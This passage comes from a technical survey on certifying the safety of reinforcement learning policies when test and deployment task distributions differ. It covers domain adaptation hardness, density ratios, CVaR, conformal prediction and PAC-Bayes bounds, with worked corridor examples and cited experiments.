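Many methods rely on covariate shift, but Ben-David and colleagues proved that combining it with only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee success. In a version of their construction, the corridors of a very large building are numbered, and the policy is tested only in odd-numbered corridors and used only in even-numbered ones. Any range of numbers contains almost equal shares of the tested and the target corridors, so the two distributions are very close by that measure. Covariate shift holds trivially because no corridor belongs to both groups. The test results would be the same whether the even-numbered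 corridors were all dry or all waxed.

A predictor's error rates on the even corridors in the two worlds add up to 100%, whatever it answers. The theorem states that for every learner and any amount of data, there is a labeling for which the learner has at least a one-half probability of getting at least half of the target wrong. If a fixed predictor is wrong on a share $e$ of the target in one world and $1-e$ in the other, a certificate that is valid in both must allow for the larger of the two, which is at least 50%.

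The first two assumptions together do suffice. For any predictor $h$ in the class, a bound from 2006 that the paper quotes gives

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{target}}(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_{\text{source}}(h)+d+\lambda$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the unlabeled distributions, and $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any predictor in the class achieves. The engineer can estimate the source error from source data and $d$ from unlabeled examples of both distributions. But $\lambda$ depends on target labels, so without them the engineer can only assume its value. In the corridor example, $d$ is close to zero whether the even corridors are dry or waxed, but $\lambda$ is close to zero if they are dry and close to 1 if they are waxed.

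The paper also warns that reweighting source examples to resemble the target can increase the target error. It describes two problems with the same source data and the same unlabeled target data. Reweighting lowers the target error from 100% to almost zero in one problem and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. The harm occurs because the same points have different labels in the source and target, which neither the source data nor the unlabeled target data can reveal.

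*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total number of examples needed grows without bound as the domain gets larger. The covariate shift assumption provides direct information only about points that occur in both samples, and in a large domain hardly any do. Physical tasks are an extreme case because no two floors, for example, are exactly alike. However, most of the examples can be unlabeled target examples, which are often easy to collect.

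*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people have read too much into hardness results of this kind. A proof by reduction shows that some subclass of adaptation problems is hard, but the problems that matter in practice may lie outside it. This is a fair point about learning, where a method that usually works is useful. A safety certificate, however, has to hold for the task the policy actually faces, so the engineer needs a reason to exclude the hard cases before ignoring them.

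### Why similar-looking tasks can differ in performance

We can expect a policy to do about as well in a new task that closely resembles the tested ones only if our definition of resemblance involves performance.

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, tried several definitions. Their training and test tasks come from the same distribution, and they ask how hard it is to find a good policy, not how to certify one. Still, one of their starting points applies directly to certificates. It is a classical result called the Simulation Lemma. Let two tasks have the same states and actions, and let a run last $H$ steps with a total reward between 0 and 1. If the rewards for any action differ by at most $\xi_r$, and the probabilities of the next state by at most $\xi_{tr}$ in total variation distance, then for every policy $\pi$

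$$|J_M(\pi)-J_{M'}(\pi)|\le H(\xi_r+\xi_{tr})$$

Corridors with $p=0.04$ and $p=0.05$ differ by 0.01 at each of five steps, so the lemma bounds the performance gap by 0.05. The actual gap of 0.042 is small but enough to turn a pass into a failure at $B=0.8$. In a corridor of 100 steps, slip probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 would look much the same to anyone watching a few steps, but the agent reaches the end with probability 0.905 in the first case and 0.366 in the second. The lemma bounds this gap only by 0.9, so it guarantees almost nothing.

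The factor $H$ matters just as much for finding a policy. If the differences per step are much smaller than $1/H$, a policy that is good in one task is good in all of them. When the differences are around $1/H$, Malik and colleagues prove that the number of queries an algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps or features. This holds even if each task is easy to solve by itself and a single policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them, a condition they call Weak Proximity. Their proof uses a tree of possible paths. With two actions and 50 steps, the tree has about $10^{15}$ paths, and small differences in reward are enough to hide the one path that is good in every task.

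Their positive result requires Strong Proximity, their term for the existence of a policy that is nearly optimal from every state in every task. An efficient algorithm then exists if the tasks share the same deterministic transitions, however much their rewards differ. The same behavior must be good in every task, and comparing the reward functions doesn't measure that.

Even a shared optimal policy is not enough for a certificate, because it does not determine how well the policy will perform on each task. In the corridor, "always move right" is optimal from every position at every slip probability $p$, but it still fails whenever $p$ exceeds 0.0436.

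For a certificate, two tasks are similar if the policy under test has a similar $J$ in both. Wall color makes no difference to a policy that reads only its position, but may be critical for one that steers by camera. To judge similarity from a description of the tasks, the engineer needs an assumption that connects the description to $J$, such as a known limit on how fast $J$ can change with $p$.

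### Experiments on unseen tasks

Experiments show how much performance can drop, but some use unseen tasks from the training distribution rather than tasks from a new one. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clearly distinguishes the two. One of its benchmarks holds out some target speeds from the same family, and the paper counts these as unseen tasks from the same distribution. In two other benchmarks, goals and obstacles cluster near the center during training and near the edges during evaluation, so the tests concentrate on regions that were rare in training.

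Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested both kinds of generalization. They built three versions of each of six simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole or making a one-legged robot hop. One version had fixed physical parameters, one drew them at random from a range around the fixed values, and one drew them from more extreme ranges on either side. For example, a pendulum's length was 1 in the fixed version, 0.75 to 1.25 in the random version, and 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version. They trained each algorithm for 15,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000.

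Interpolation meant training and testing on the random version, so the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Extrapolation meant testing on a different distribution. Its score was the geometric mean of the success rates from training on fixed and testing on random, training on fixed and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme. The algorithms below used the same simple network, and the figures are averages over the six problems.

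| Algorithm | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |

A2C and PPO are standard training methods, and EPOpt concentrates PPO's training on the environments where the policy does worst. EPOpt-PPO beat A2C on the training distribution but not outside it, where the difference was within the variation between runs. Results vary much more between individual problems. On pole balancing, A2C scored 100% on interpolation and 94% on extrapolation. On the hopping robot, PPO fell from 86% in the fixed version to 40% in the random version and 10% in the extreme one. These drops are this large partly because the researchers chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

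In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied catastrophes in new environments from the training distribution. In a simple grid world, agents that performed almost perfectly in 1,000 training environments still ran into catastrophes in unseen ones. Combining several networks to represent uncertainty and adding a classifier that recognizes dangerous actions reduced the number of catastrophes but did not eliminate them. Because the distribution did not change, a certificate based on separate test tasks would have accounted for these failures.

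Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a diabetes treatment simulator in which a policy recommends insulin doses and meals. It covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 with and without one, each for children, adolescents and adults. They trained eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, using a single patient for each combination of diabetes type and age group, then tested the policies' safety, without retraining, on nine other patients with different insulin sensitivity and absorption rates.

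The policies had to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80% of the time, and keep a risk index that penalizes both low and high glucose below 5. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average. On the new patients, none of the seven met either. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, from 83–89% to 74–78%. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time on both groups.

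Meeting a limit on one training patient does not establish a statistical bound over patients, so there was no certificate here that could have failed. Even if that patient had been drawn at random and had not influenced the policy, a single success would certify only $\varepsilon=99\%$. The test episodes also lasted seven simulated days, compared with one in training, which may explain part of the drop.

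Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks the policy's recommendations as the policy runs. The shield predicts the patient's glucose after each of the policy's most likely actions and lowers the probability of those that seem to lead out of the safe range. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates. The table gives the average effect on the new patients. The counts without a shield are the shielded scores minus the reported gains.

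| Diabetes type | Average gain in time in range | Algorithms meeting both requirements, unshielded | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 4.5 points | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Type 2, pump | 7.8 points | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Type 2, no pump | 4.4 points | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract are for two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, on type 2 patients with a pump. In patients without a pump, the shield made glucose levels more variable for three algorithms. It also did little for PCPO, since it can only choose among the policy's candidate actions. These figures are all averages over patients, so they don't show how many patients were safe.

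The shield has its own guarantee. It rejects actions whose predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 with a probability of at most 5%, for example, an action that passes the check keeps the patient above 70 with a probability of at least 95% over the prediction period. The running system is less strict, because it makes rejected actions less likely instead of impossible and suspends the forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80.

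The guarantee also requires the predictor to be accurate enough for the new patient, which rollouts on the training patient cannot establish. The predictor adapts to each patient using recent readings, which are target data, but Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may still make its forecasts wrong.

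## When the target contains known tasks in new proportions

In the supplement to their paper, Kostas and colleagues suggest a way to certify a policy for a target that differs from the source. The engineer certifies the policy's CVaR, its average performance on, say, the worst 1% of source tasks, instead of its mean over all of them. The engineer then assumes that average performance on the target will be no worse than this CVaR. If so, the certified CVaR is also a lower bound on the target average. Kostas and colleagues did not test the method.

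The assumption is hard to check because it concerns performance on the target, which is what the engineer wanted to find out. A condition on the tasks would be easier to check, for instance by counting the kinds of floor in the second building. Such a condition exists when the target consists of known tasks in new proportions.

### The density ratio

The density ratio $r(M)$ is how many times more likely a task $M$ is under the target than under the source. In the crude source, 90% of corridors have $p=0.02$ and 10% have $p=0.10$. If the target has equal shares of both, the ratio is $0.5/0.9\approx 0.56$ for corridors with $p=0.02$ and $0.5/0.1=5$ for those with $p=0.10$. Its average over the source is $0.9\times(0.5/0.9)+0.1\times 5=1$. The average is always 1 when the source can produce every target task.

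Weighting by the ratio turns source averages into target averages. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the task,

$$\mathbb E_{M\sim D'}[f(M)]=\mathbb E_{M\sim D}[r(M)\,f(M)]$$

Setting $f=J$ gives the average performance on the target. Setting $f$ to 1 for tasks with $J<B$ and to 0 for the rest gives the share of target tasks that the policy fails.

The identity requires $J$ to be the same for a given task in the source and the target. This holds by definition if the policy is frozen and $M$ is the complete environment. It can fail if the engineer computes the ratio from an incomplete description of the task, such as "tiled corridor" when only the second building waxes its tiles. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, give the example of predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Two groups may have the same mix of crimes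 but differ in income or location, which the data do not record, so the risk for the same crime may differ between the groups.

### CVaR as the worst average over many targets

Suppose the engineer doesn't know the target but knows that no task is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely there as in the source. The policy's average is lowest when the worst tasks are as likely as this limit allows. Their probabilities add up to 1 when they make up the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the source, so the lowest possible average is the average over those tasks, which is the CVaR at level $\alpha$.

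The proof takes one line. Let $c$ be the performance level that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of source tasks from the rest. Since $r$ averages 1 over the source,

$$\mathbb E_D[rJ]=c+\mathbb E_D[r(J-c)]\;\ge\;c-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_D[(c-J)^+]=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(J)$$

The inequality drops the tasks above $c$, which can only raise the average, and gives every task below $c$ the largest permitted ratio. The opponent's target makes the two sides equal, so

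$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(J)=\min_{D':\;r\le 1/\alpha}\;\mathbb E_{D'}[J]$$

Duchi and colleagues prove the same result for losses, where high values are bad, and state it in terms of subpopulations. A subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the source has a density ratio of at most $1/\alpha$, and any target within that limit is such a subpopulation. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) likewise describes CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$.

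In the corridor example, the target with equal shares has a largest ratio of 5, which corresponds to $\alpha=0.2$. Its average performance is $(0.904+0.590)/2\approx 0.747$, the same as the source's CVaR at 0.2. No target whose largest ratio is at most 5 has a lower average. The 1% that Kostas and colleagues mention corresponds to a ratio of 100.

The ratio limit is sufficient for their assumption but not necessary. In a building where every corridor has $p=0.05$, $J$ is 0.774, which is above 0.747, even though the source never produces such a corridor. But the engineer could rely on this only by knowing $J$ in that building. The ratio limit requires no knowledge of target performance, and one certified CVaR covers every target within the limit at once, including any chosen after seeing the test results.

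The CVaR must be taken over tasks, not single episodes. Duchi and colleagues similarly distinguish the average loss for a given input from the loss on one example, and show that using the latter is too pessimistic whenever outcomes involve chance. In the crude source, about 12.7% of episodes end in a slip. The worst 10% of episodes are therefore all failures, with a CVaR of 0, whereas the worst 10% of corridors have a CVaR of 0.590. The CVaR over episodes also guards against the agent becoming unluckier within the same corridor, which a change in task proportions cannot cause.

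Training methods use CVaR too. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) concentrates training on difficult tasks, which amounts to optimizing CVaR, and treats the hard tail as a shifted version of the original task distribution. Such training may produce a better policy, but the engineer still needs separate test tasks to certify it.

### From $\varepsilon$ to $w\varepsilon$

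A failure-rate certificate carries over even more simply. If the ratio never exceeds $w$, then

$$\Pr_{D'}[J<B]=\mathbb E_D\big[r\cdot\mathbf 1\{J<B\}\big]\;\le\;w\,\Pr_D[J<B]\;\le\;w\varepsilon$$

A source certificate of 5% becomes a target certificate of 15% at $w=3$. The confidence stays the same because the step involves no new sampling. Any valid source certificate works, including one from the theorem by Schnitzer and colleagues that accounts for estimating performance from rollouts.

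To certify a failure rate of at most 5% on the target at $w=3$, the engineer needs to certify at most 1.67% on the source. At 99% confidence, this takes 275 tasks without a failure, compared with 90 when the distributions match. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) calls the equivalent rule for predictors a conservative baseline, because the target's actual failure rate is typically far below the limit.

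One reason the rule can be loose is that it doesn't account for how much less common the passing tasks become. With $\varepsilon=0.15$ and $w=5$, it gives a failure bound of 75% for the target with equal shares, but the true rate is 50%. No corridor's ratio is below 0.56, so at least $0.56\times 0.85\approx 47\%$ of target corridors pass, and at most 53% fail. This second bound is tighter when failures are common and the smallest ratio is not close to zero.

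The rule is also loose when a high ratio applies to very few tasks. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source, and the target mixes 99% source with 1% subgroup. The ratio in the subgroup is about 21, so the rule would raise $\varepsilon=4\%$ to 84%. But even if the policy fails on every task in the subgroup, the target's failure share is at most $0.99\times 4\%+1\%\approx 5\%$.

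A sharper rule covers both kinds of case where high ratios are rare. The policy's failure rate on the target is at most the total target probability of the share $\varepsilon$ of source tasks with the highest ratios, because the worst it can do is fail on exactly those tasks. This works even if the ratio has no upper limit. For example, if a task parameter follows a bell curve in the source and the target has the same curve moved up by one standard deviation, the ratio grows without limit in the upper tail and $w\varepsilon$ gives no bound. But the 1% of source tasks with the highest ratios make up only 9.2% of the target, so $\varepsilon=1\%$ becomes 9.2%, and 5% becomes 26%.

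### How many tasks the CVaR bound needs

The sample bound on CVaR guarantees nothing until $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, the share of tasks that it gives the lowest possible score, falls below $\alpha$. The engineer therefore needs

$$n>\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}$$

The table gives this minimum for $\delta=0.1$. Its last column shows how many tasks are needed to certify at least 90% of the true value in the easiest case, where every tested task has the same $J$ and the lowest possible score is zero.

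| $\alpha$ | Largest ratio covered | Minimum number of tasks | Tasks to certify 90% of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 29 | 2,879 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 461 | 46,052 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 11,513 | 1,151,293 |

For the worst 1%, the bound needs over eleven thousand test tasks to rise above the lowest possible score, and about a million to come close to the true value. A simulator may be able to generate that many tasks, but a fleet of physical robots could not test them.

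These numbers are specific to this bound. It relies on the DKW inequality, which controls the whole distribution of performance at once and is therefore loose in the tail. An engineer who fixes a threshold in advance can bound the failure rate instead. If 2,302 corridors all pass at $B=0.8$, then at the same 90% confidence the source failure rate is at most 0.1%. With a ratio of up to 100, at most 10% of target tasks fail, so the target average is at least $0.9\times 0.8=0.72$. At this sample size, the CVaR bound at $\alpha=0.01$ would still be vacuous. The failure-rate approach requires a policy that almost never fails on the source.

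The CVaR bound also treats $J$ as known in every tested task, an assumption that Schnitzer and colleagues identify in the analysis by Kostas and colleagues. Each value of $J$ can be replaced with a lower bound that is wrong with probability at most $\beta$. All $n$ lower bounds hold together with probability at least $1-n\beta$, so the total probability of error is at most $\delta+n\beta$.

### When the engineer knows the ratio

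An engineer who knows the target's proportions doesn't have to prepare for the worst target within a limit. Importance weighting multiplies each tested task's result by the task's density ratio and averages the products. With 90 good and 10 slippery corridors, the weighted average is $(90\times 0.56\times 0.904+10\times 5\times 0.590)/100\approx 0.747$, which is the target's true average even though the engineer ran no tests there.

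The price is a less precise estimate, since half of the weight now rests on ten corridors. A common rule of thumb expresses this as an effective sample size, which for ratios $r_1,\dots,r_n$ is

$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i r_i\big)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}$$

In this example, the effective sample size is 36, so the 100 source corridors give about as much information as 36 from the target. Pournaderi's theory gives the rule some support. For any method that sets a single performance cutoff from the data, there is some distribution of scores for which the error is at least as large as this reduction in sample size implies, up to a constant factor.

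*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses rejection sampling instead of weights. The method keeps each tested example with probability $r/w$, where $w$ is the largest value of $r$. The kept examples are a random sample from the target, so Clopper–Pearson and the other standard bounds apply unchanged. In the corridor example, the method keeps all ten slippery corridors and about ten of the 90 good ones. On average it keeps $n/w$ tasks, here 20 of 100.

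Each entry is a method's lower bound, at 90% confidence, on the target average, whose true value is 0.747. The entries are calculated assuming that the sample has the source's exact proportions and that rejection sampling keeps exactly the expected tasks.

| Method | 100 source corridors | 1,000 source corridors |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$, target unknown | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Weighted average, Hoeffding | 0.21 | 0.58 |
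| Weighted average, empirical Bernstein | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Rejection sampling, then Hoeffding | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the weighted scores, which is now 0 to 5, so knowing the target exactly gives a slightly worse result than preparing for all targets within a ratio of 5. Rejection sampling gives a better result, even though it discards four fifths of the data. But because the selection is random, two engineers with the same data can get different certificates, and an engineer who repeats the selection until the result looks good loses the guarantee.

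Park and colleagues motivate their method with a car that is trained on images from day and night but drives only at night. If half of the images were taken at night, the ratio is 2 for those and 0 for the rest. They call this change in proportions a rate shift. On rate shifts they built from an image collection, their method kept the error within its limit, while several existing methods did not.

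### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each prediction a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and it uses errors on held-out examples to determine how large that set should be. When the method is applied to tasks, the engineer fixes $\varepsilon$ and calculates a floor that the next task's performance will reach with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, rather than fixing $B$ and calculating $\varepsilon$.

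*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to known ratios. The engineer sorts the tested tasks by performance and gives each a weight proportional to its ratio. The engineer also weights the next task and treats it as if it had the lowest possible score. The floor is the highest level with at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the total weight below it. For 100 corridors in the crude proportions and $\varepsilon=20\%$, the floor without weights is 0.904, and half of the target corridors would fall below that. With weights, the floor is 0.590. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar example with two groups whose frequencies differ between source and target.

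Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created the shift by resampling the test data with known probabilities, so they knew the ratio exactly. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals did so in 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised the latter figure to 90.8%, but results varied more between splits because the effective sample size was smaller.

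That 90% is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. Pournaderi points out that even without a shift, about half of large samples produce a set that fails more often than intended. The method therefore has no separate $\delta$ and is not a certificate in the sense used so far. Pournaderi adds a $\delta$ by running the weighted method at a stricter level than the engineer needs, using a margin calculated from the density ratio. If the margin would use up the whole permitted failure rate, the method gives no useful guarantee.

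That margin depends mainly on the average ratio in the part of the target where the ratio is highest, and less on the maximum ratio. In the example with the rare subgroup, the average over the top 5% of the target is 5.2 and the maximum is 21. With 10,000 source tasks, the weighted method is about as precise as an ordinary one with 1,900 tasks, while rejection sampling keeps only about 480 of the source tasks.

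### When the ratio is an estimate

Exact ratios are rare, but they occur when the user causes the shift. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) reweight data from a safe policy to judge a new one. The ratio is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one, and a program can compute both. They also use data from the safe policy to choose a cap on this ratio, and enforce the cap when the new policy runs. Similarly, an operator who assigns robots to buildings can lower the largest ratio by refusing some slippery buildings.

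Otherwise the engineer has to estimate the ratio, typically from descriptions of target tasks without any rollouts. Pournaderi shows that a certificate computed with a fixed estimated ratio holds for the target that the estimate describes. For the real target, the engineer must add an error $\Delta$ to the failure rate, which is unknown but at most the total variation distance between the two targets. If the engineer assumes that 50% of target corridors are slippery and the true share is 60%, a certificate with a limit of 55% could be correct for the assumed target but false for the real one, and more source rollouts would not reveal the mistake.

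Only errors related to performance matter. For example, misjudging how many corridors have blue walls does no harm if the policy's only input is the agent's position. In one set of Pournaderi's experiments, $\Delta$ was as little as a tenth of the total variation distance.

Confidence intervals for the ratios restore a full guarantee. Park and colleagues calculate the certificate for the worst combination of ratios within these intervals, and add the probability that the intervals are wrong to $\delta$. Suppose the engineer knows that 10% of source corridors are slippery, inspects 100 random target corridors and finds 50 slippery ones. At 99% confidence, the target share is at most about 62%, so the ratio could be as high as 6.2 instead of the estimated 5. A source certificate with $\delta=0.01$ then gives a target certificate at 98% confidence. Counting is enough to find the interval when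 there are two kinds of corridor, but for tasks described by continuous quantities, Park and colleagues need assumptions about how smoothly the distributions vary.

### Where the guarantee fails

All these methods require the target to lie within the source's support. *KMM-CP* (2026), which estimates the weights in conformal prediction, states this assumption explicitly.

A violation is easy to miss. Suppose 10% of target corridors have $p=0.15$ and the other two kinds make up 45% each. The ratios for the known kinds are 0.5 and 4.5, which average 0.9 over the source instead of 1. The missing 0.1 is the share of new tasks. But conformal weights are rescaled to add up to 1, which hides the gap, so the engineer would calculate a failure share of 50% when the true share is 55%. Checking the average ratio before rescaling helps, but with 250 corridors it varies by about 0.08 by chance, so a gap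 of 0.1 is only weak evidence of new tasks.

A very large ratio causes similar trouble even within the support. In the earlier example, fresh wax is found in one source corridor in a thousand and in half of the target corridors, so the ratio is 500. If the sample of 250 contains no freshly waxed corridor, every corridor in it has a ratio of about 0.5. The weights are then all equal, so the effective sample size is the full 250 even though the sample misses half of the target. The engineer therefore can't safely set $w$ to the largest ratio in a sample, as Pournaderi also warns, and has to get the limit from knowledge of the two distributions.

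The bound on the target, like the one on the source, applies to the average over tasks, not to each task. For a person who only uses slippery corridors, the target is 100% slippery and the ratio is 10. The source certificate of $\varepsilon=0.15$ then gives a limit of 150%, which guarantees nothing.

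## When the target lies within a stated statistical distance

A limit on the density ratio has to hold for every task, however rare, whereas a statistical distance measures the whole change in the task distribution as a single number. The engineer states a shift budget $\rho$, and the certificate then covers every target within that distance of the source. Two common choices are total variation distance and KL divergence, and each has its own rule for converting $\varepsilon$ into a bound for the target.

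### Total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D',D)=\sup_A\big|\Pr_{D'}[A]-\Pr_D[A]\big|$$

If 10% of source corridors and 50% of target corridors are slippery, the distance is 0.4. "The policy fails in this task" is also an event, so its probability can rise by at most $\rho$. A source certificate of $\varepsilon$ therefore becomes a target certificate of

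$$\varepsilon+\rho$$

at the same confidence. With $\varepsilon=0.15$ and $\rho=0.4$, at most 55% of target corridors fail. The true share is 50%, and the rule $w\varepsilon$ gave 75%.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) proves this rule for a program that stops an optimization solver early and guarantees a nearly optimal answer in most problems. One version of the theorem has a separate $\delta$ for the calibration data, like the certificates here. The theorem also adds $\rho$ to bounds on averages, which is correct only for quantities between 0 and 1. If a quantity ranges from $a$ to $b$, its average can change by up to $(b-a)\rho$.

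Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, treat the same budget as a fraction $\rho$ of the probability that can move anywhere. In the worst case, all of it moves from passing tasks to failing ones. They prove that coverage, the probability that a prediction set contains the true answer, then falls by exactly $\rho$. Someone who knows only the total variation distance therefore can't improve on the rule, and no amount of source testing can bring the target certificate below $\rho$.

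### KL divergence

The KL divergence is the expected logarithm of the density ratio under the target:

$$\mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,D)=\mathbb E_{M\sim D'}\big[\ln r(M)\big]$$

For the corridor target with equal shares, it is $0.5\ln 0.56+0.5\ln 5\approx 0.51$. The order matters, because exchanging source and target gives 0.37.

To convert a certificate, suppose the engineer records only whether the policy passes or fails in each task. This reduces the two distributions to two coins, which show "fail" with probability $p$ in the source and $q$ in the target. Discarding information can't increase the KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. The divergence between the coins is therefore also at most $\rho$:

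$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\rho$$

The engineer doesn't know $p$, but the largest permitted $q$ rises with $p$, so the engineer can safely use $\varepsilon$ in its place. The target certificate is the largest $q$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,\varepsilon)\le\rho$. This $q$ has no simple formula, but the engineer can find it by trying a few values.

For $\varepsilon=5\%$ and $\rho=0.0819$, a guess of $q=0.15$ gives a divergence of 0.070, which is within the budget, and $q=0.16$ gives 0.083, just over it. The largest $q$ within the budget is 15.9%.

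Pinsker's inequality also gives a valid certificate. It bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.202 here, so the failure rate on the target is at most about 25%. This bound is looser than the direct conversion because it adds the same 20 percentage points however rarely the policy fails in the source. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the direct conversion gives 3.2%, while Pinsker's inequality still gives 20.3%. To raise a failure rate from 0.1% to 20%, a target would have to make failing tasks 200 times more likely, which takes a KL divergence of about 0.88.

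### PAC-Bayes control

So far the engineer has certified a fixed policy on separate test tasks. With PAC-Bayes bounds, the engineer can use the same tasks for training and certification. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) applies these bounds to robots that must work in new environments. Its first version, from 2018, assumed a single distribution of environments, and the revision added a form of the bound that allows the target distribution to differ. According to the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), robot learning increasingly uses such bounds, both to certify policies and as training objectives.

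In this method, the engineer chooses a prior probability distribution $P_0$ over policies before seeing any tasks, for example by giving 50 candidate policies equal probability. After seeing $N$ tasks, the engineer can then choose a second distribution $P$, the posterior, in any way. The robot draws its policy from $P$.

Let the cost $C$ of a run lie between 0 and 1. Write $C_S(P)$ for the average cost on the training tasks and $C_D(P)$ for the expected cost on a new task from the source. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training tasks,

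$$C_D(P)\;\le\;C_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

This KL divergence compares two distributions over policies and does not measure any change in the tasks. The bound includes it because the same tasks are used both to train the policy and to certify it. If training puts all the weight on one of the 50 policies, the divergence is $\ln 50\approx 3.9$. With 1,000 tasks, a training cost of 0.08 and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.16. Majumdar and colleagues compute their final certificates with a tighter version, which bounds the binary KL divergence between $C_S$ and $C_D$ directly. In this example, the tighter bound is 0.13.

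The certificate bounds the expected cost, averaged over tasks and over policies drawn from $P$. It gives no separate guarantee for a single policy that an engineer draws and keeps. Like other bounds on an average, it also doesn't limit the share of tasks in which $J$ falls below a threshold.

### The robust bound, step by step

Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to every target distribution $D'$ with $\mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,D)\le\rho$. Their main tool is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which limits how much an average can rise when the distribution changes.

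1. Define an artificial distribution $G$ that makes each environment $e^C/Z$ times as likely as the source does, where $Z=\mathbb E_D[e^C]$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $G$ favors environments with high costs.

2. Compare the target with $G$. Taking logarithms gives
$$\mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,G)=\mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,D)-\mathbb E_{D'}[C]+\ln Z$$

3. A KL divergence is never negative, so the right side is at least zero. Rearranging it and inserting the budget gives the inequality:
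$$\mathbb E_{D'}[C]\;\le\;\rho+\ln\mathbb E_D\big[e^{C}\big]$$

4. The expectation on the right concerns only the source, so training tasks can provide a bound on it. The rescaled cost $(e^C-1)/(e-1)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound therefore applies to it. Undoing the rescaling gives
$$C_{D'}(P)\le\rho+\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb E_{P}\big[e^{C_i}\big]+(e-1)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}\right)$$

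Here $C_i$ is the cost in training task $i$, which depends on the policy drawn from $P$.

If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the collision probability in the source is at most 5%, step 3 gives a bound of $0.0819+\ln(1+1.718\times 0.05)\approx 0.164$ for the earlier budget, close to the 15.9% from the binary KL divergence. But this form of the inequality is loose for small budgets. At $\rho=0$, where the source and target distributions are the same, it gives a bound of 8.2% rather than 5%.

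Majumdar and colleagues therefore use the formula in step 4 to choose $P$, but calculate the certificate they report differently. They first bound the source cost with the tighter PAC-Bayes version, then find the largest target cost whose binary KL divergence from that bound is at most $\rho$. The second step is the conversion from the previous subsection, applied to an average cost instead of a failure rate.

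### The obstacle-avoidance test

Majumdar and colleagues tested the robust bound on a simulated ground vehicle that steers between cylinders using a depth sensor. The loss for a run is 1 if the vehicle collides and 0 otherwise. All cylinders in one environment have the same radius, between 0.10 and 1.10 meters, and the vehicle's radius is 0.27 meters. In training, the cylinder radius follows a Beta(0.8, 1.25) distribution scaled to this range, which favors thin cylinders. In the target distribution, the radius is uniform over the range, so the average radius is 0.11 meters larger. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.0819.

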